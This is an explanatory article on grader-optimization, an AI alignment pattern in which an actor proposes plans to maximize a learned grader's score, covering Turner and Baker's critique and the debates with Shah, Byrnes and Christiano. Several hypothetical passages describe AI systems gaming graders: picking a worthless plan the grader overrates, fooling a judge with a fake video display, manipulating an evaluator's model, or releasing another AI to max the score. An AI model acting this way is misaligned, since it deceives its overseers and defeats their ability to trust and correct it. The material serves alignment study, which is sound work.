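# Grader-optimization: aligning an AI by having an actor propose plans that a learned grader scores highly

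## The actor, the grader and the two tasks

Grader-optimization is an approach to AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. It builds an AI from two parts: an actor that searches for plans and proposes them, and a grader that scores each plan. The actor's main or only aim is a high score. The designers hope that a good enough grader will make this safe, because the highest-scoring plans will then be ones they would have wanted. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and Garrett Baker named the pattern in 2022 while arguing that it cannot work.

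### An AI that is meant to make diamonds

Turner and Baker explain the pattern with an AI whose designers want an enormous number of diamonds. They deliberately chose a simple goal. Hardly anyone disagrees about what a diamond is, as people do about what a good society looks like, so any problem in the example does not come from the complexity of human values.

The actor proposes plans, which are sequences of actions such as buying land, ordering machinery and hiring staff. The grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield. It might be a neural network, a panel of experts or a formula that counts diamonds in a simulation. G(p) is the grade of a plan p, and V(p) is the plan's true value to the designers, here the number of diamonds it would actually produce. The designers would use V as the grader if they had direct access to it, but they don't.

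The actor looks through the plan space, the set of all plans it could propose, and its aim is to choose

p* = argmax G(p).

Argmax picks the option with the highest score from a set. It returns the option, not the score. For example, the maximum of G might be 40,000, while the argmax is "build a factory". The designers instead want a plan for which V(p) is high. Four plans with made-up figures show how the two aims can lead to the same plan at first and to different plans later.

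| Plan | Grade G(p) | True value V(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Run one diamond press for a year | 200 | 200 |
| Open a mine on a known deposit | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Run a factory of 200 presses for a year | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Run a factory for cubic zirconia, a clear stone that this grader counts as diamond | 900,000 | 0 |

Without the last row, the factory of presses has both the highest grade and the highest value, so an actor that aims at G picks the best plan for the designers. With the last row, the actor picks the zirconia factory and the designers get nothing. The grader was exactly right about the other three plans, but that doesn't help the designers, because argmax picks the plan with the highest grade instead of averaging over all four.

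Some errors are harmless. If the grader had scored the zirconia plan at 30,000, a gross mistake, the actor would still have chosen the 200 presses. Other errors are harmful but tolerable. If the grader had correctly scored zirconia at zero but underrated the presses at 4,000, the actor would have chosen the mine, and the designers would have had 5,000 diamonds instead of 40,000. The worst errors place a worthless plan above the best good one. Alignment researchers use the term "adversarial input" for a plan that earns a high grade through the grader's error.

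### Policies, rewards and reward models

The table assumes the actor already has its aim. In practice, designers would have to train the actor to have it, and some training terms are easy to confuse with terms for grading.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. In modern systems the rule is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A reward is a number the training process assigns to what the agent has done. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to adjust the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

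A policy-gradient update is one standard way to make the adjustment. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. After the agent has taken the action and the training process has assigned the reward R, the weights θ change as follows:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the gradient, the direction to move the weights to make action a more probable. R sets how far to move them, and the learning rate α is a constant that scales every step. For example, a robot at a fork in a path, with a diamond to the left, might have a policy with a single weight θ, so that it goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the robot goes left half the time. If it goes left and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the diamond, the gradient is 0.5, so with α = 1 the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability of going left rises to about 0.62. A second success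 raises the probability to about 0.71. Going right earns a reward of 0 and leaves the weight unchanged.

In this formula, the reward only sets the size of a step. The robot doesn't need to observe the reward, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the robot will seek it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner (2022) describes an agent that earns reward for putting away trash. The update strengthens whatever computations produced the trash-clearing actions. Whether the trained agent cares about clean floors, reward or something else is a separate question.

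For many tasks, such as giving helpful answers in a chat, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. Developers therefore collect judgments from people or other AI systems, train a second network, the reward model, to predict how good an output is, and use its predictions as the reward. When the judgments come from people, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Wojtowicz and colleagues (2026) call the standard approach to aligning AI systems. The same software could serve as a reward model or a grader. A reward model's scores are used to change the policy's weights during training, whereas the actor aims for high scores from the grader when it plans.

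### The two tasks

Turner and Baker divide the diamond project into two tasks, using the established terms outer alignment and inner alignment. Outer alignment is to find a sufficiently good grader, meaning a G whose highest-graded plans also have a high V. Inner alignment is to train the actor to propose plans p for which G(p) is as high as possible. Ideally the actor would find the argmax, but Turner and Baker also count an actor that only tries to get high grades.

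If both tasks succeed, the actor proposes a plan with a top grade, plans with top grades have high value, and so the designers get a plan with high value. Either task can fail without the other. In the zirconia row, the inner task succeeds completely, since the actor does exactly what its designers trained it to do, but the outer task fails. For the reverse case, imagine an excellent grader that scores zirconia at zero, and an actor that came out of training with its own aim of building the largest factory it can. That actor proposes the largest factory regardless of what the factory makes, so the grader has no influence on the result.

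### The older definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined the two names for a somewhat different division. A learning algorithm searches through possible weights for a network that does well by some criterion, which the paper calls the base objective. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected return, the total reward the agent can expect to collect. The search may occasionally find a network that itself runs a search, for example by predicting the outcomes of several plans and selecting one. Such a network has its own criterion, which the paper calls the mesa-objective, after a Greek word for "below". Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion the learning algorithm found that produced good performance in training.

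The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match the programmers' intentions, and the inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective.

The paper illustrates the inner gap with a toy example. An agent learns to navigate mazes, and its base objective is worth 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that seeks red things would earn exactly the same scores as one that seeks doors. When the trained agent enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may head for a door, or it may navigate just as skillfully to a red object.

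As defined in 2019, the inner alignment problem applied only to networks that run a search of their own, and Hubinger and colleagues thought developers might be able to prevent such networks from arising. People soon also used "inner alignment" more loosely, to cover any agent whose abilities carry over to new situations while its objective does not. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger reserved the term for the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and used "objective robustness" for the general problem.

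He later restated both definitions in terms of what he calls a training story, which consists of a training goal and a training rationale. The goal describes the model that the developers hope to get, and the rationale explains why training should produce that model rather than another. In the version that Turner quotes, outer alignment is the problem of finding a loss or reward function such that a model that optimizes for it would be desirable. (A loss is a penalty, so training pushes a loss down and a reward up.) Inner alignment is the problem of finding a training rationale that leads to such a model, one that really does optimize for the function developers trained it on.

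The restatement changes the outer question from whether a formula matches an intention, as in 2019, to whether anybody should want there to be an agent whose goal is that formula. This agent is already close to Turner and Baker's actor, and Hubinger himself came to regard the closeness as a flaw in the terms. In a passage that Turner quotes, he writes that his biggest mistake in formulating the terms was to presume a method, in which developers first look for a loss function that matches their intentions and then aim for a model whose goal is to optimize it.

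### From scoring episodes to scoring plans

Turner reconstructs the reasoning for using one function both to score episodes for the training process and to score plans for the actor. An agent that makes diamonds has to consider a range of plans, at least implicitly, and choose one that actually leads to diamonds. To choose, it has to grade them. So the designers should supply a grading procedure that scores diamond-producing plans highest, and they may as well use the same procedure for feedback while they train the agent.

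Grading plans is much harder than scoring episodes. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, scored after it happens. Because a plan is graded before it is carried out, the grader can be wrong about what the plan will lead to as well as about whether that result is good. There are also far more plans to score. Training scores only the episodes that take place, perhaps some millions of them. If an actor has ten possible actions at each of fifty steps, there are 10^50 possible plans, and any one of them could get the highest grade.

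A single mistake also does more harm in a grader than in a reward function. One mistaken reward moves the weights by one step, and later episodes may reverse that step, whereas one mistaken grade at the top of the ranking decides what the AI does. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training ends, a network's actions no longer depend on the base objective, which here is the reward function. An actor that aims at high grades still depends on G every time it plans.

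Turner illustrates the difference with an AI that navigates mazes, each with a gold coin at the end. A person watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button when the AI appears to have reached the coin by properly solving the maze. A clever AI could fool this judge by replacing the window with a display that shows a convincing video while the AI touches a silver coin in the real room. An agent that aims for the judge's approval would consider the display an excellent plan, but an agent that came out of training caring about gold coins would consider it a waste of effort, so for that agent the weakness in the judging need never matter.

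Turner set the case out as a dialogue between himself and Hubinger, who agreed that it represented his views reasonably well. In the dialogue, Hubinger agrees in principle but argues that developers would probably need to supply more rewards than this to rule out an agent that also goes for silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception during training. They should therefore still worry about inputs that fool the judge. The two positions differ on how much a flawed judge can harm the training of an agent that was never meant to seek the judge's approval.

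Turner mainly criticizes graders that score plans, but he thinks similar criticisms apply to graders that score states of the world or entire histories of the universe.

### Where the term came from

The phrase "grader optimization" dates from a 2022 essay by Turner and Baker, the first of three posts on graders. Turner asked several readers what they had taken from it and concluded that he had failed to get his points across to many of them, so he made the same case again in a second post, which he wrote alone. The third post describes the kind of agent he would prefer, one that holds the goal itself and doesn't need a grader that can't be fooled.

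Turner's essay on inner and outer alignment, from the same year, restates the argument in those older terms. The strategy he criticizes has three steps: capture what people want in a loss function to a very high degree, train the AI with that function, and get the AI to care exclusively about optimizing it. He drew this summary from an interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, though he does not claim that it is Christiano's favourite plan. He objects less to some other versions of outer and inner alignment. Under a definition that Hubinger gave him privately, for example, rewarding an agent for getting gold coins is supposed to make it care about gold coins, and Turner judged this compatible with some of his own accounts of how training could go well.

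## What counts as grader-optimization and what does not

Some readers took Turner's first essay as an objection to every AI that contains a grader. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders, which are never updated, score plans only by their consequences, and are applied to an enormous range of plans. Byrnes thought the difference between valuing a thing and valuing an evaluation of it was a separate matter. After the two talked, Turner attributed the disagreement to his own unclear writing and added a clarification to the essay, dated 26 December 2022. He wrote that grader-optimization means that the grade is the main or only quantity the actor optimizes, not just that the optimization includes a grader.

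Whether an agent is a grader-optimizer depends on its goal in planning. An agent that wants diamonds may score each plan it considers and carry out the one with the highest score, but it uses the scores to get diamonds. A grader-optimizer's goal is the high score itself. It may still care about diamonds as a means to that goal, because plans that produce diamonds sometimes score highly, as the factory of 200 presses did.

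An agent is a grader-optimizer if it aims at the grade, however skilled it is. Turner treats this as separate from how closely the agent approximates argmax. Even a clumsy actor counts if it aims at the grade, while a very capable agent that aims at diamonds does not.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner and Baker explain the difference with a parable. A boy wastes his time at school and keeps getting into trouble, and his mother wants him to take his education seriously. Suppose she can choose what he will care about. She might make him care intensely about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and Turner and Baker call this boy evaluation-child. Or she might make him care about working hard and behaving well, in which case he is value-child.

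Each boy picks a plan every day. Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother that predicts what a plan would lead to, rates it separately for hard work and good behaviour, and adds the two ratings. He chooses the plan with the highest total he can find. Value-child predicts what a plan would lead to and drops it if he would end up slacking off.

At first the two boys behave alike and the mother relaxes. Then evaluation-child gets a little smarter and learns more about her, including that she has a crush on his gym teacher. Because of the crush, she unconsciously favors plans that put him near the gym, and his model of her has the same bias. So he works a little less and spends more time near the teacher.

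As he becomes much smarter, he studies the model and sketches its procedure as a computer program. The procedure has flaws, as human judgment does. Perhaps the model rates a good day's work at 8 or 9 but returns 10 million if he makes a series of strange scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted 63 degrees to the left. He makes the scribbles, because he cares only about the rating. Value-child, meanwhile, keeps working hard. He also thinks about how his values might drift as he grows up and tries to prevent it, because a lazier future self would do less of what he cares about now.

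Finally, both boys become superintelligent. Evaluation-child can now recite an argument so persuasive that his model of his mother returns the largest number it can hold. His conduct at school then no longer affects the rating. Turner and Baker add a worse possibility in a footnote. Evaluation-child might need fewer steps to build and release a second AI, designed to make the model return that number, than to compose the argument himself. That would leave more of the plan's steps free to vary, and each variation would be another plan with the top rating. Most top-rated plans would then involve releasing a dangerous AI, so even a random choice among them would probably end in disaster.

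Evaluation-child consults only his model of his mother, so the real mother never has to see the scribbles or hear the argument. She succeeded in raising a boy who cares about her evaluations, which was her aim.

Turner and Baker claim only that value-child has no reason to look for the scribbles. They also write that a superintelligent agent's values do matter and that something else could quite possibly go wrong.

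Overrating a plan doesn't make an agent a grader-optimizer. The commenter tailcalled imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and dying when a friend attempts it. Turner agreed that this could happen. But value-child loses by such a mistake and would want to avoid it, whereas evaluation-child gains whenever his model overrates a plan.

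### What the definition leaves out

Training a network with a grader is not grader-optimization, because the definition applies only to what the trained agent wants. Rewards change the agent's weights but do not determine what it will want.

In actor-critic training, a common form of reinforcement learning, a second network called the critic estimates how well the actor is doing, and these estimates guide changes to the actor's weights. Turner told a reader that he chose the word "grader" over the more familiar "critic" because "critic" might have made people think he opposed using an evaluating network in training, which he didn't.

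Turner also leaves out ordinary planning. Someone who thinks of a few plans, judges each by gut feeling and picks the best has used a grader without aiming at its output. One commenter wondered whether this stays true if she considers a great many plans. Turner thought so, and his answer contains a useful test. Suppose she were offered the plan that, of all possible plans, she would rate highest by gut feeling. She might be curious to see it, but she wouldn't strongly want to carry it out, since it could easily be one that only seems good to her. A grader-optimizer would want exactly that plan.

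Reward tampering is also different from grader-optimization. An agent tampers when it interferes with the physical process that produces its reward, for example by breaking into the computer that runs the grader and changing the score. Turner's grader needn't physically exist. It could be defined as the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so no actor can bribe or threaten him, but an actor can still search for a plan he would have overrated. One commenter complained that the first essay switched between a grader out in the world and a grader in the agent's head. Turner replied that none of his arguments depended on the grader being out in the world, and said he would edit the essay to make this clear.

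Researchers already had a remedy for tampering, known as an observation-utility maximizer. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, explains it by first describing an agent whose designers have put its utility function in a box. (A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome.) The box sends the agent rewards, and the agent plans to get as much reward as possible. It alters the box once it understands that this would bring more reward. An observation-utility maximizer, which Demski discusses with reference to work by Daniel Dewey, instead applies the function directly to the futures it imagines. It uses its current function to score even a future in which it has altered that function, so it sees no benefit in the alteration.

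Turner says his criticism covers this design too. Suppose an observation-utility maximizer's utility function is the grader from the diamond example, which counts cubic zirconia as diamond. The agent considers reprogramming the function to return a huge number, but rejects the plan because its present function counts no diamonds in that future. It then considers the zirconia factory, which its present function scores at 900,000, and builds it. The agent has not tampered with its utility function. It chose the plan whose score was most inflated by an error that was in the function from the start. Turner points out that evaluation-child works the same way, because he applies his model of his mother directly to the futures he imagines.

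This makes it harder to say how value-child differs. He too judges imagined futures by what he cares about now, and if his idea of hard work had a flaw like the zirconia grader's, he might also choose a plan that benefits from the flaw. Turner answers that value-child's values guide his thinking and are not a module whose output he tries to raise.

### The definition applied to particular agents

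Turner uses himself as a simple example. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother today and chooses the one that sounds most fun, he is not a grader-optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would evaluate as most fun. He would then gladly accept a plan that tricked him into expecting fun but delivered none. In the first case he would reject that plan, because he wants to have fun with his brother.

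Turner also gave his readers a quiz about two men named Bill. The first Bill finds his workshop windows shattered and his diamonds gone. He considers calling the police, spends a few more seconds on other ideas, and then decides not to work out more explanations because that would take time he could use to try to recover the diamonds. Turner says this Bill is not a grader-optimizer. Bill evaluates his options, and even how long to keep evaluating them, but he does so to get the diamonds back.

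The second Bill, who lies down on his bed, is a grader-optimizer. He has only ever wanted to believe that he has acquired real diamonds, and he doesn't care how he comes to believe it. As a boy he fooled himself with plans that merely mentioned having lots of diamonds. Later he studied psychology and neuroscience to get better at deluding himself. Turner admits that the story leaves unclear whether the grade he is after is the judgment his brain will actually make in the future or an abstract standard for whether he has come up with a promising plan.

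A hedonist, meaning someone who does things in order to feel good about them, resembles the second Bill. Such a person is a grader-optimizer to the extent that the feeling is a judgment on plans and they plan mainly to obtain it. Someone who enjoys helping friends but would refuse a pill that gave the same pleasure without the help is not a grader-optimizer.

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every possible sequence of actions and takes the one with the highest expected reward. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who debated the definition with Turner, gives AIXI as an example of a grader-optimizer because it maximizes only a reward that comes from outside it. That reward arrives through a physical channel, which can be tampered with. Designers could prevent this tampering by giving AIXI a fixed utility function to apply to imagined futures.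 It would still be a grader-optimizer by Turner's definition, because he allows the grader to be a mathematical function that assigns an expected utility to every sequence of actions.

An agent can meet the definition and be harmless. One reader proposed a grader that gives a score of 1 to the plan of sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and 0 to every other plan. An agent that maximizes this score will carry out that plan. Turner accepted the example and narrowed his warning to agents that have to find plans their designers could not have specified.

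Whether an agent counts as a grader-optimizer doesn't depend on how good its judges are. Turner counts even an AI that searches for the future that an idealized, far wiser humanity would rate highest. He doesn't count an AI that has human values, or one that works out which program a wise and altruistic branch of humanity would recommend, runs it and shuts itself off. The first and last of these designs might consult the same imaginary people, but only the first has a reason to look for plans that would fool them, because it aims at their ratings.

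A commenter doubted that asking for a program was any safer. The commenter argued that the idealized judges could work out the same program themselves, give a grade of 1 to the plan "run this program and shut down", and give 0 to everything else. A simple text comparison would then be enough to check a plan, and nothing could fool it. Turner agreed that this would work if comparing text were enough. But he tentatively held to his view, because he suspected that the judges would have to figure out what a proposed program does, perhaps in an unfamiliar programming language, and that an actor could then get a dangerous program past them.

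A program that samples n answers from a language model and returns the one with the best score is harder to classify. It seems to fit because it selects only by score, but the language model may not be optimizing for the score, and the comparison step can only choose among the sampled answers. Suppose that one answer in a million fools the grader. With n = 16, the program will draw such an answer about once in 62,500 runs, while an actor that understood the grader could write one deliberately on the first try.

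Turner has said that an agent can qualify as a grader-optimizer either by intending to get high grades or by actually performing an argmax. On that reading, the program comes closer to being one as n grows, but he doesn't say how large n must be.

### Doing what feels right and seeking the feeling

People tend to choose plans that strike them as good ideas. One commenter on the first essay concluded from this that human brains more or less work by optimizing the output of a plan grader, and that nobody could feasibly build a general AI that didn't do the same. Turner strongly disagreed and suspected that the commenter was confusing a thing with a description of it.

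Byrnes later distinguished two claims that he thought Turner had conflated. He takes the grader in a human brain to be, roughly, the feeling that a plan is a good idea. The first claim, that people do what they feel motivated to do, is nearly a tautology, and he can't imagine from the inside what it would be like for it to be false. The second is that people plan in order to feel that a plan is a good idea. This is true of some people, whom Byrnes calls hedonists, but not of people in general.

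Byrnes compared an agent's model of the world to a map, with the agent's goals somewhere on it. The goals can be in the part that represents diamonds, or in the part that represents the agent's own evaluating module (or some other grader) giving a high score. The evaluating module picks the plan in both cases, but the agent is seeking a grade only if its goal is in the second part. Byrnes thought there were obvious reasons why powerful reinforcement learning might turn a diamond-seeking agent into a grade-seeker, but he didn't think this was inevitable.

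Turner replied that he had kept expecting to disagree but hadn't really found anything to disagree with. He did not object to an AI in which an evaluating module picks the plans.

Byrnes's map handles the two Bills well, since it places one's goal at the diamonds and the other's at his own belief about diamonds. But it also implies that an observation-utility maximizer isn't seeking a grade, although Turner's criticism was supposed to cover that agent. The agent counts diamonds in imagined futures and picks the future with the most, so its goal is the diamonds, or what its function takes to be diamonds. It needn't represent its own evaluating module.

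### The search for a criterion

Shah asked about almost exactly this kind of agent. *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), the third of Turner's posts on graders, had ended with a preliminary outline of a program for an agent like value-child. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. Its world model predicts the consequences, and a component for valuing diamonds scores the prediction. The agent then generates five possible changes to the plan, goes through them in order, and adopts the first one that raises the score. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement, and then it acts.

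This looked like a grader-optimizer to Shah, because the changes seemed to have no purpose except to raise the output of the diamond component. He asked for a definition that would exclude the program but include the agents that would plausibly come out of established alignment proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. The definition also had to imply a high risk of disaster that didn't apply equally to values-executors, Turner's name for agents that aim at the thing itself. Without such a definition, Shah saw no reasonable argument for giving up the established proposals in favour of Turner's.

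Turner's first answer was that his program uses its world model to predict how many diamonds a plan will lead to, while a grader-optimizer would predict the number a diamond grader will give. For the zirconia factory, an accurate world model predicts 0 diamonds and a grade of 900,000, so the two agents make opposite choices.

Shah replied that both agents use the output of some predictive model to choose plans. Turner's agent relies on its world model to detect tricks, while the grader-optimizer relies on its world model and a grader. If the world model misclassified zirconia as diamond, Turner's agent would build the factory too. A grader might work if it could examine plans closely and gave low grades to those that would deceive or replace it. On this view, Turner needed to show that the grader would be much worse than the world model at detecting tricks, which he couldn't do with a definition.

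Shah tentatively suggested two criteria. The first was that a grader-optimizer's grader is complicit, meaning that it gives high grades to plans for fooling graders. Turner rejected this because the grader in his example is only the target, and Shah himself doubted that complicity would cover agents that aim at human approval. The second was that a grader-optimizer's planner has a model of the grader. But Turner expects values-executors to understand their own judgment and protect it from deception, which they could hardly do without a model of it.

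Turner then tried several definitions of his own. In one, a grader-optimizer makes decisions mainly based on an evaluating module's outputs and tries to make those outputs as high as possible. In another, it plans over the grader's evaluation of a plan, while other agents only use a grader to raise or lower their own estimates of plans. He didn't think any of these definitions was sufficient. He said he had relied on examples partly because he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction he wanted to draw.

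He was more confident that the difference was real. He compared his program to gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors but doesn't reliably find the weights with the lowest possible error. Similarly, he argued, an agent that adopts small improvements to a plan is not searching for the plan with the highest possible grade. Shah thought that treating gradient descent as a search for the lowest error was a decent first approximation.

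Turner first told Shah that changing the scoring component would be enough to turn his program into a grader-optimizer, but later said the part that generates plans would have to change too. An agent rewarded for high grades would have learned to think of plans such as studying how the grader works, whereas an agent rewarded for diamonds would mostly think of plans involving diamonds. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman likewise differ both in the plans they think of and in how they judge them.

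This is a plausible account of how two trained agents might differ. But Shah pointed out that the account depends on what each agent's training rewarded, while Turner's original argument had set training aside and considered only the finished agent's motives. Turner suggested that they at least agreed on which agents were grader-optimizers. Shah disagreed, saying he still had no coherent concept that included agents aiming at approval but excluded Turner's program.

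Another commenter, replying to *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, questioned whether there were two kinds of agent at all. The commenter thought the features Turner admired in value-child were matters of degree that designers could combine as they liked. For example, an agent can search close to familiar plans or far from them, and it can be better or worse at predicting its own thoughts. Turner conceded that alignment researchers should reason about mechanisms much more than they do. He still saw a natural category, though he had no good general definition of a values-executor either.

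### Whether the pattern is utility maximization renamed

One commenter also objected that Turner had discovered nothing new. An agent that has a fixed utility function and picks the best of all possible plans is the textbook optimal agent, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the standard model of AI. The commenter thought an actor with a grader was the same agent described in fancier language, so it made no sense to call it a pattern for alignment.

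The commenter is right that choosing p to maximize G(p) is mathematically utility maximization with G as the utility function. But the formula doesn't specify what G measures. It describes both an agent that maximizes diamonds and one that maximizes somebody's opinion about diamonds, and these agents would choose differently about the zirconia factory. The term "grader-optimization" is useful if it marks this difference, but not if people apply it to every agent that maximizes a function.

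Turner makes a similar reply to the suggestion that a grade is just an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. He imagines two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white. He expects that superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds despite their different goals, but he doesn't expect this of an AI that aims at evaluations of diamonds. He concludes that an evaluation of diamonds isn't even close to being a goal about diamonds. The comparison shows that two goals can differ without disastrous results, but because Turner begins with people who already care about diamonds, it doesn't show that training would produce anything as reliable as a diamond fanatic.

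### How sharp the boundary is

The distinction is clear for an agent that can distinguish a plan's grade from its results. Suppose we offer such an agent a plan that it expects to earn a top grade but produce no diamonds. The Bill in the workshop would refuse the plan, while an AI that aims only for a high grade from a diamond grader would accept it.

Nobody can make that offer to an agent that has only one number for each plan. For an observation-utility maximizer that counts diamonds, the number is both the grade and the agent's best estimate of the diamonds, so it can't see a plan as both highly graded and a failure. The same is true of Turner's program unless its world model also covers the agent's own scoring, as he intends it to. Whether such agents end up exploiting errors in their own scoring depends on how widely they search, what plans their training has led them to think of and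 how large the errors are. These all vary by degree, and classifying an agent as a grader-optimizer or a values-executor doesn't determine any of them.

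## Why researchers divide the problem this way

The case for an actor and a grader is mostly practical, since the division turns one hard problem into smaller ones that people can study separately. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano, who worked on several of the proposals that Turner criticizes, said he mostly uses "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" for a two-step strategy. Developers first find "an objective that captures what humans want well enough to be getting on with". Then they build a system that has "internalized that objective in some sense", or at least one that optimizes for nothing else.

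Daniel Filan, the host, asked whether this was an objective for the system to adopt or one for ranking systems. Christiano admitted that he was equivocating between the two. The objective starts out as a way to rank systems or reward good behaviour, and developers then hope the system will use the same standard, or something like it, to choose its actions.

The standard doesn't have to be perfect. The reward has to track what people would want in the situations the agent can reach, closely enough that the agent can't predict where the two differ. Christiano explained this in comments on a draft of *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, which Turner reports in a footnote. A diamond grader with small random errors might pass this test, but one that counts cubic zirconia as diamond fails as soon as the actor learns of the mistake.

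Christiano also said that many approaches to alignment don't divide this way. He doubts that a finished solution will have separate pieces for outer and inner alignment. He values the division because it gives researchers a smaller problem to start on.

### Judging a plan can be easier than devising one

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, gives an example from programming in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a language model writes an entire code base, people will struggle to judge it because it may contain many subtle bugs, which people are not good at finding. But if a second model points out a possible bug, people can check it much more easily than they could have found it. Leike's general principle is that evaluation is easier than generation.

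If judging work is easier than doing it, people can train an AI to do things they can't do themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most basic method Christiano describes, needs only a person who can tell which of two attempts at a task is better. Someone who can't cook can still say which of two soups tastes better, and could help train a robot that cooks better than any of its judges.

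Some mathematical problems have answers that are clearly easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 by multiplying. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it.

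The post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* guesses that its author and Christiano differ mainly because Christiano believes checking solutions is generally easy. A commenter on the post traces this belief to people who have spent a lot of time on problems in NP. Those problems are a biased sample, since a problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check.

A task can be easier to judge than to solve and still be hard to judge. Christiano says he would find it very hard to tell which of two infrastructure bills was better. Writing a good bill may be harder still, so Leike's principle could be true of legislation without giving anyone a usable grader. Judging may sometimes even be harder than solving. A programmer writing her own code can keep to methods she understands, but a reviewer has to understand whatever methods the programmer chose.

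How much easier it is to judge ideas than to produce them seems to depend on the subject. One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that people recognize robust formulations in mathematics, computer science and physics much more easily than they produce them, and added that recognition can take real work and still be easier than invention. Another found this convincing but noted that people often compare alignment research to philosophy, where vague concepts make ideas harder to judge. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* takes an intermediate position, that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

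### Carrying human judgment to a more capable actor

An AI has to learn from people what they want, and it can do so in several ways. It could copy what they do, but then it would also copy their mistakes, and it couldn't learn a task that nobody can demonstrate. It could instead infer people's goals from their behaviour, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. To outperform people this way, it would have to separate their values from their errors, and Christiano says that no data cleanly separates the two. For example, if a man buys a ring with a zirconia stone, he may have wanted a cheap ring, or he may have thought the stone was a diamond.

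Developers can train a grader simply by asking people which result they prefer. An actor with more computing power or experience than those people can then look for results they would like even better.

Christiano splits the task of writing good legislation into an optimization problem and a prediction problem. The optimization problem is to write a bill that does well by some standard, and developers can easily build systems that surpass people at this by adding computing power. The prediction problem is to say which bill would actually be good, and he considers it unclear how a system trained on human judgments would surpass people at that.

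The judges' task also depends on when they judge. Christiano imagines an AI that writes emails for him. He could rate each email before it goes out, but an AI that had sent a hundred billion emails might know much better than he does which ones get replies. He could wait for his friend's answer and rate the whole exchange. Or he could wait three years and judge how much the AI's decisions had contributed to a lasting friendship. The longer he waits, the less he has to predict, but the more opportunity the AI has to manipulate the evidence he judges by.

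A grader that scores plans before they are carried out can't use their results. An AI could instead predict a video of the future each plan would lead to, so that people can pick the future they like best. Christiano is wary of this too, because a planner could do well by setting up a pleasant village in front of the camera while the rest of the world was in a terrible state.

### Working on one part at a time

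Dividing the problem lets researchers assume that one part works while they study the other. When Christiano works on the outer part, he assumes that no single decision can do much harm. Developers could then keep retraining the AI as it acts. The AI would behave badly for a while in unfamiliar situations, but developers would train it on those episodes. He thinks this would lead to a good outcome if the reward function was good enough.

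The other part of the work is to build an AI that never causes a catastrophe, assuming developers can recognize one. Good average performance isn't enough for this. Christiano gives the example of a system that appears to work well but decides to start killing people in one out of every quadrillion decisions.

He prefers these assumptions to assuming that an AI will adopt whatever objective its developers train it on. The assumption that no single decision can do much harm is about the AI's surroundings, so researchers still have to solve everything else. But if they assume that some part of the AI works well, they may unknowingly assume away most of the difficulty. For example, if nobody can train an actor to aim at a grader's scores, a grader designed for such an actor won't be much use, however good it is.

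Turner's essay on inner and outer alignment includes a dialogue with an imagined advocate, who gives another argument for the division. The advocate says developers have much more control over a reward function than over the values an AI learns, so it makes sense to express the goal in the reward function. The advocate points to the large body of mathematics on reward functions, including a theorem Turner proved, but Turner answers that this mathematics doesn't seem very helpful for alignment.

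Turner thinks reward can be useful without expressing the goal. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treats help even though the trainer doesn't care about lifted paws. But Turner accepts that developers can simply reward an AI for winning at chess, because a program has access to the whole board and can check who has won.

### Changing the goal without rebuilding the planner

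If the goal is in a separate grader, developers can change the goal by replacing the grader, and keep the same actor. An actor that searches for argmax G(p), the plan p that the grader G scores highest, will look for ways to make diamonds if G counts diamonds. If developers replace G with a grader that counts emeralds, the same actor will look for ways to make emeralds.

Christiano hopes for something similar in neural networks. He worries that training will produce a network that has learned a great deal about the world and uses this knowledge to pursue a goal that people don't want. He would like to keep the knowledge and discard the goal.

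He illustrates the idea with an AI that he admits is very unrealistic. It turns its observations into facts, applies rules of inference to derive more facts, and finally looks for an action that, according to those facts, leads to somebody pressing its reward button. Developers could instead train a system with the same knowledge to report the facts it derives. People would follow the reasoning step by step, since someone who has seen the facts from step n − 1 can much more easily judge a fact derived at step n. Developers could then search for an action whose reported consequences people consider good.

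The plan becomes harder if the AI doesn't think in human terms. Christiano imagines an AI that represents the world as atoms bouncing around. It could easily find the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, but it has no concept of happiness to plan with. It can predict when a person would say that people are happy, but developers who use this prediction as a substitute may get people who only look happy on camera.

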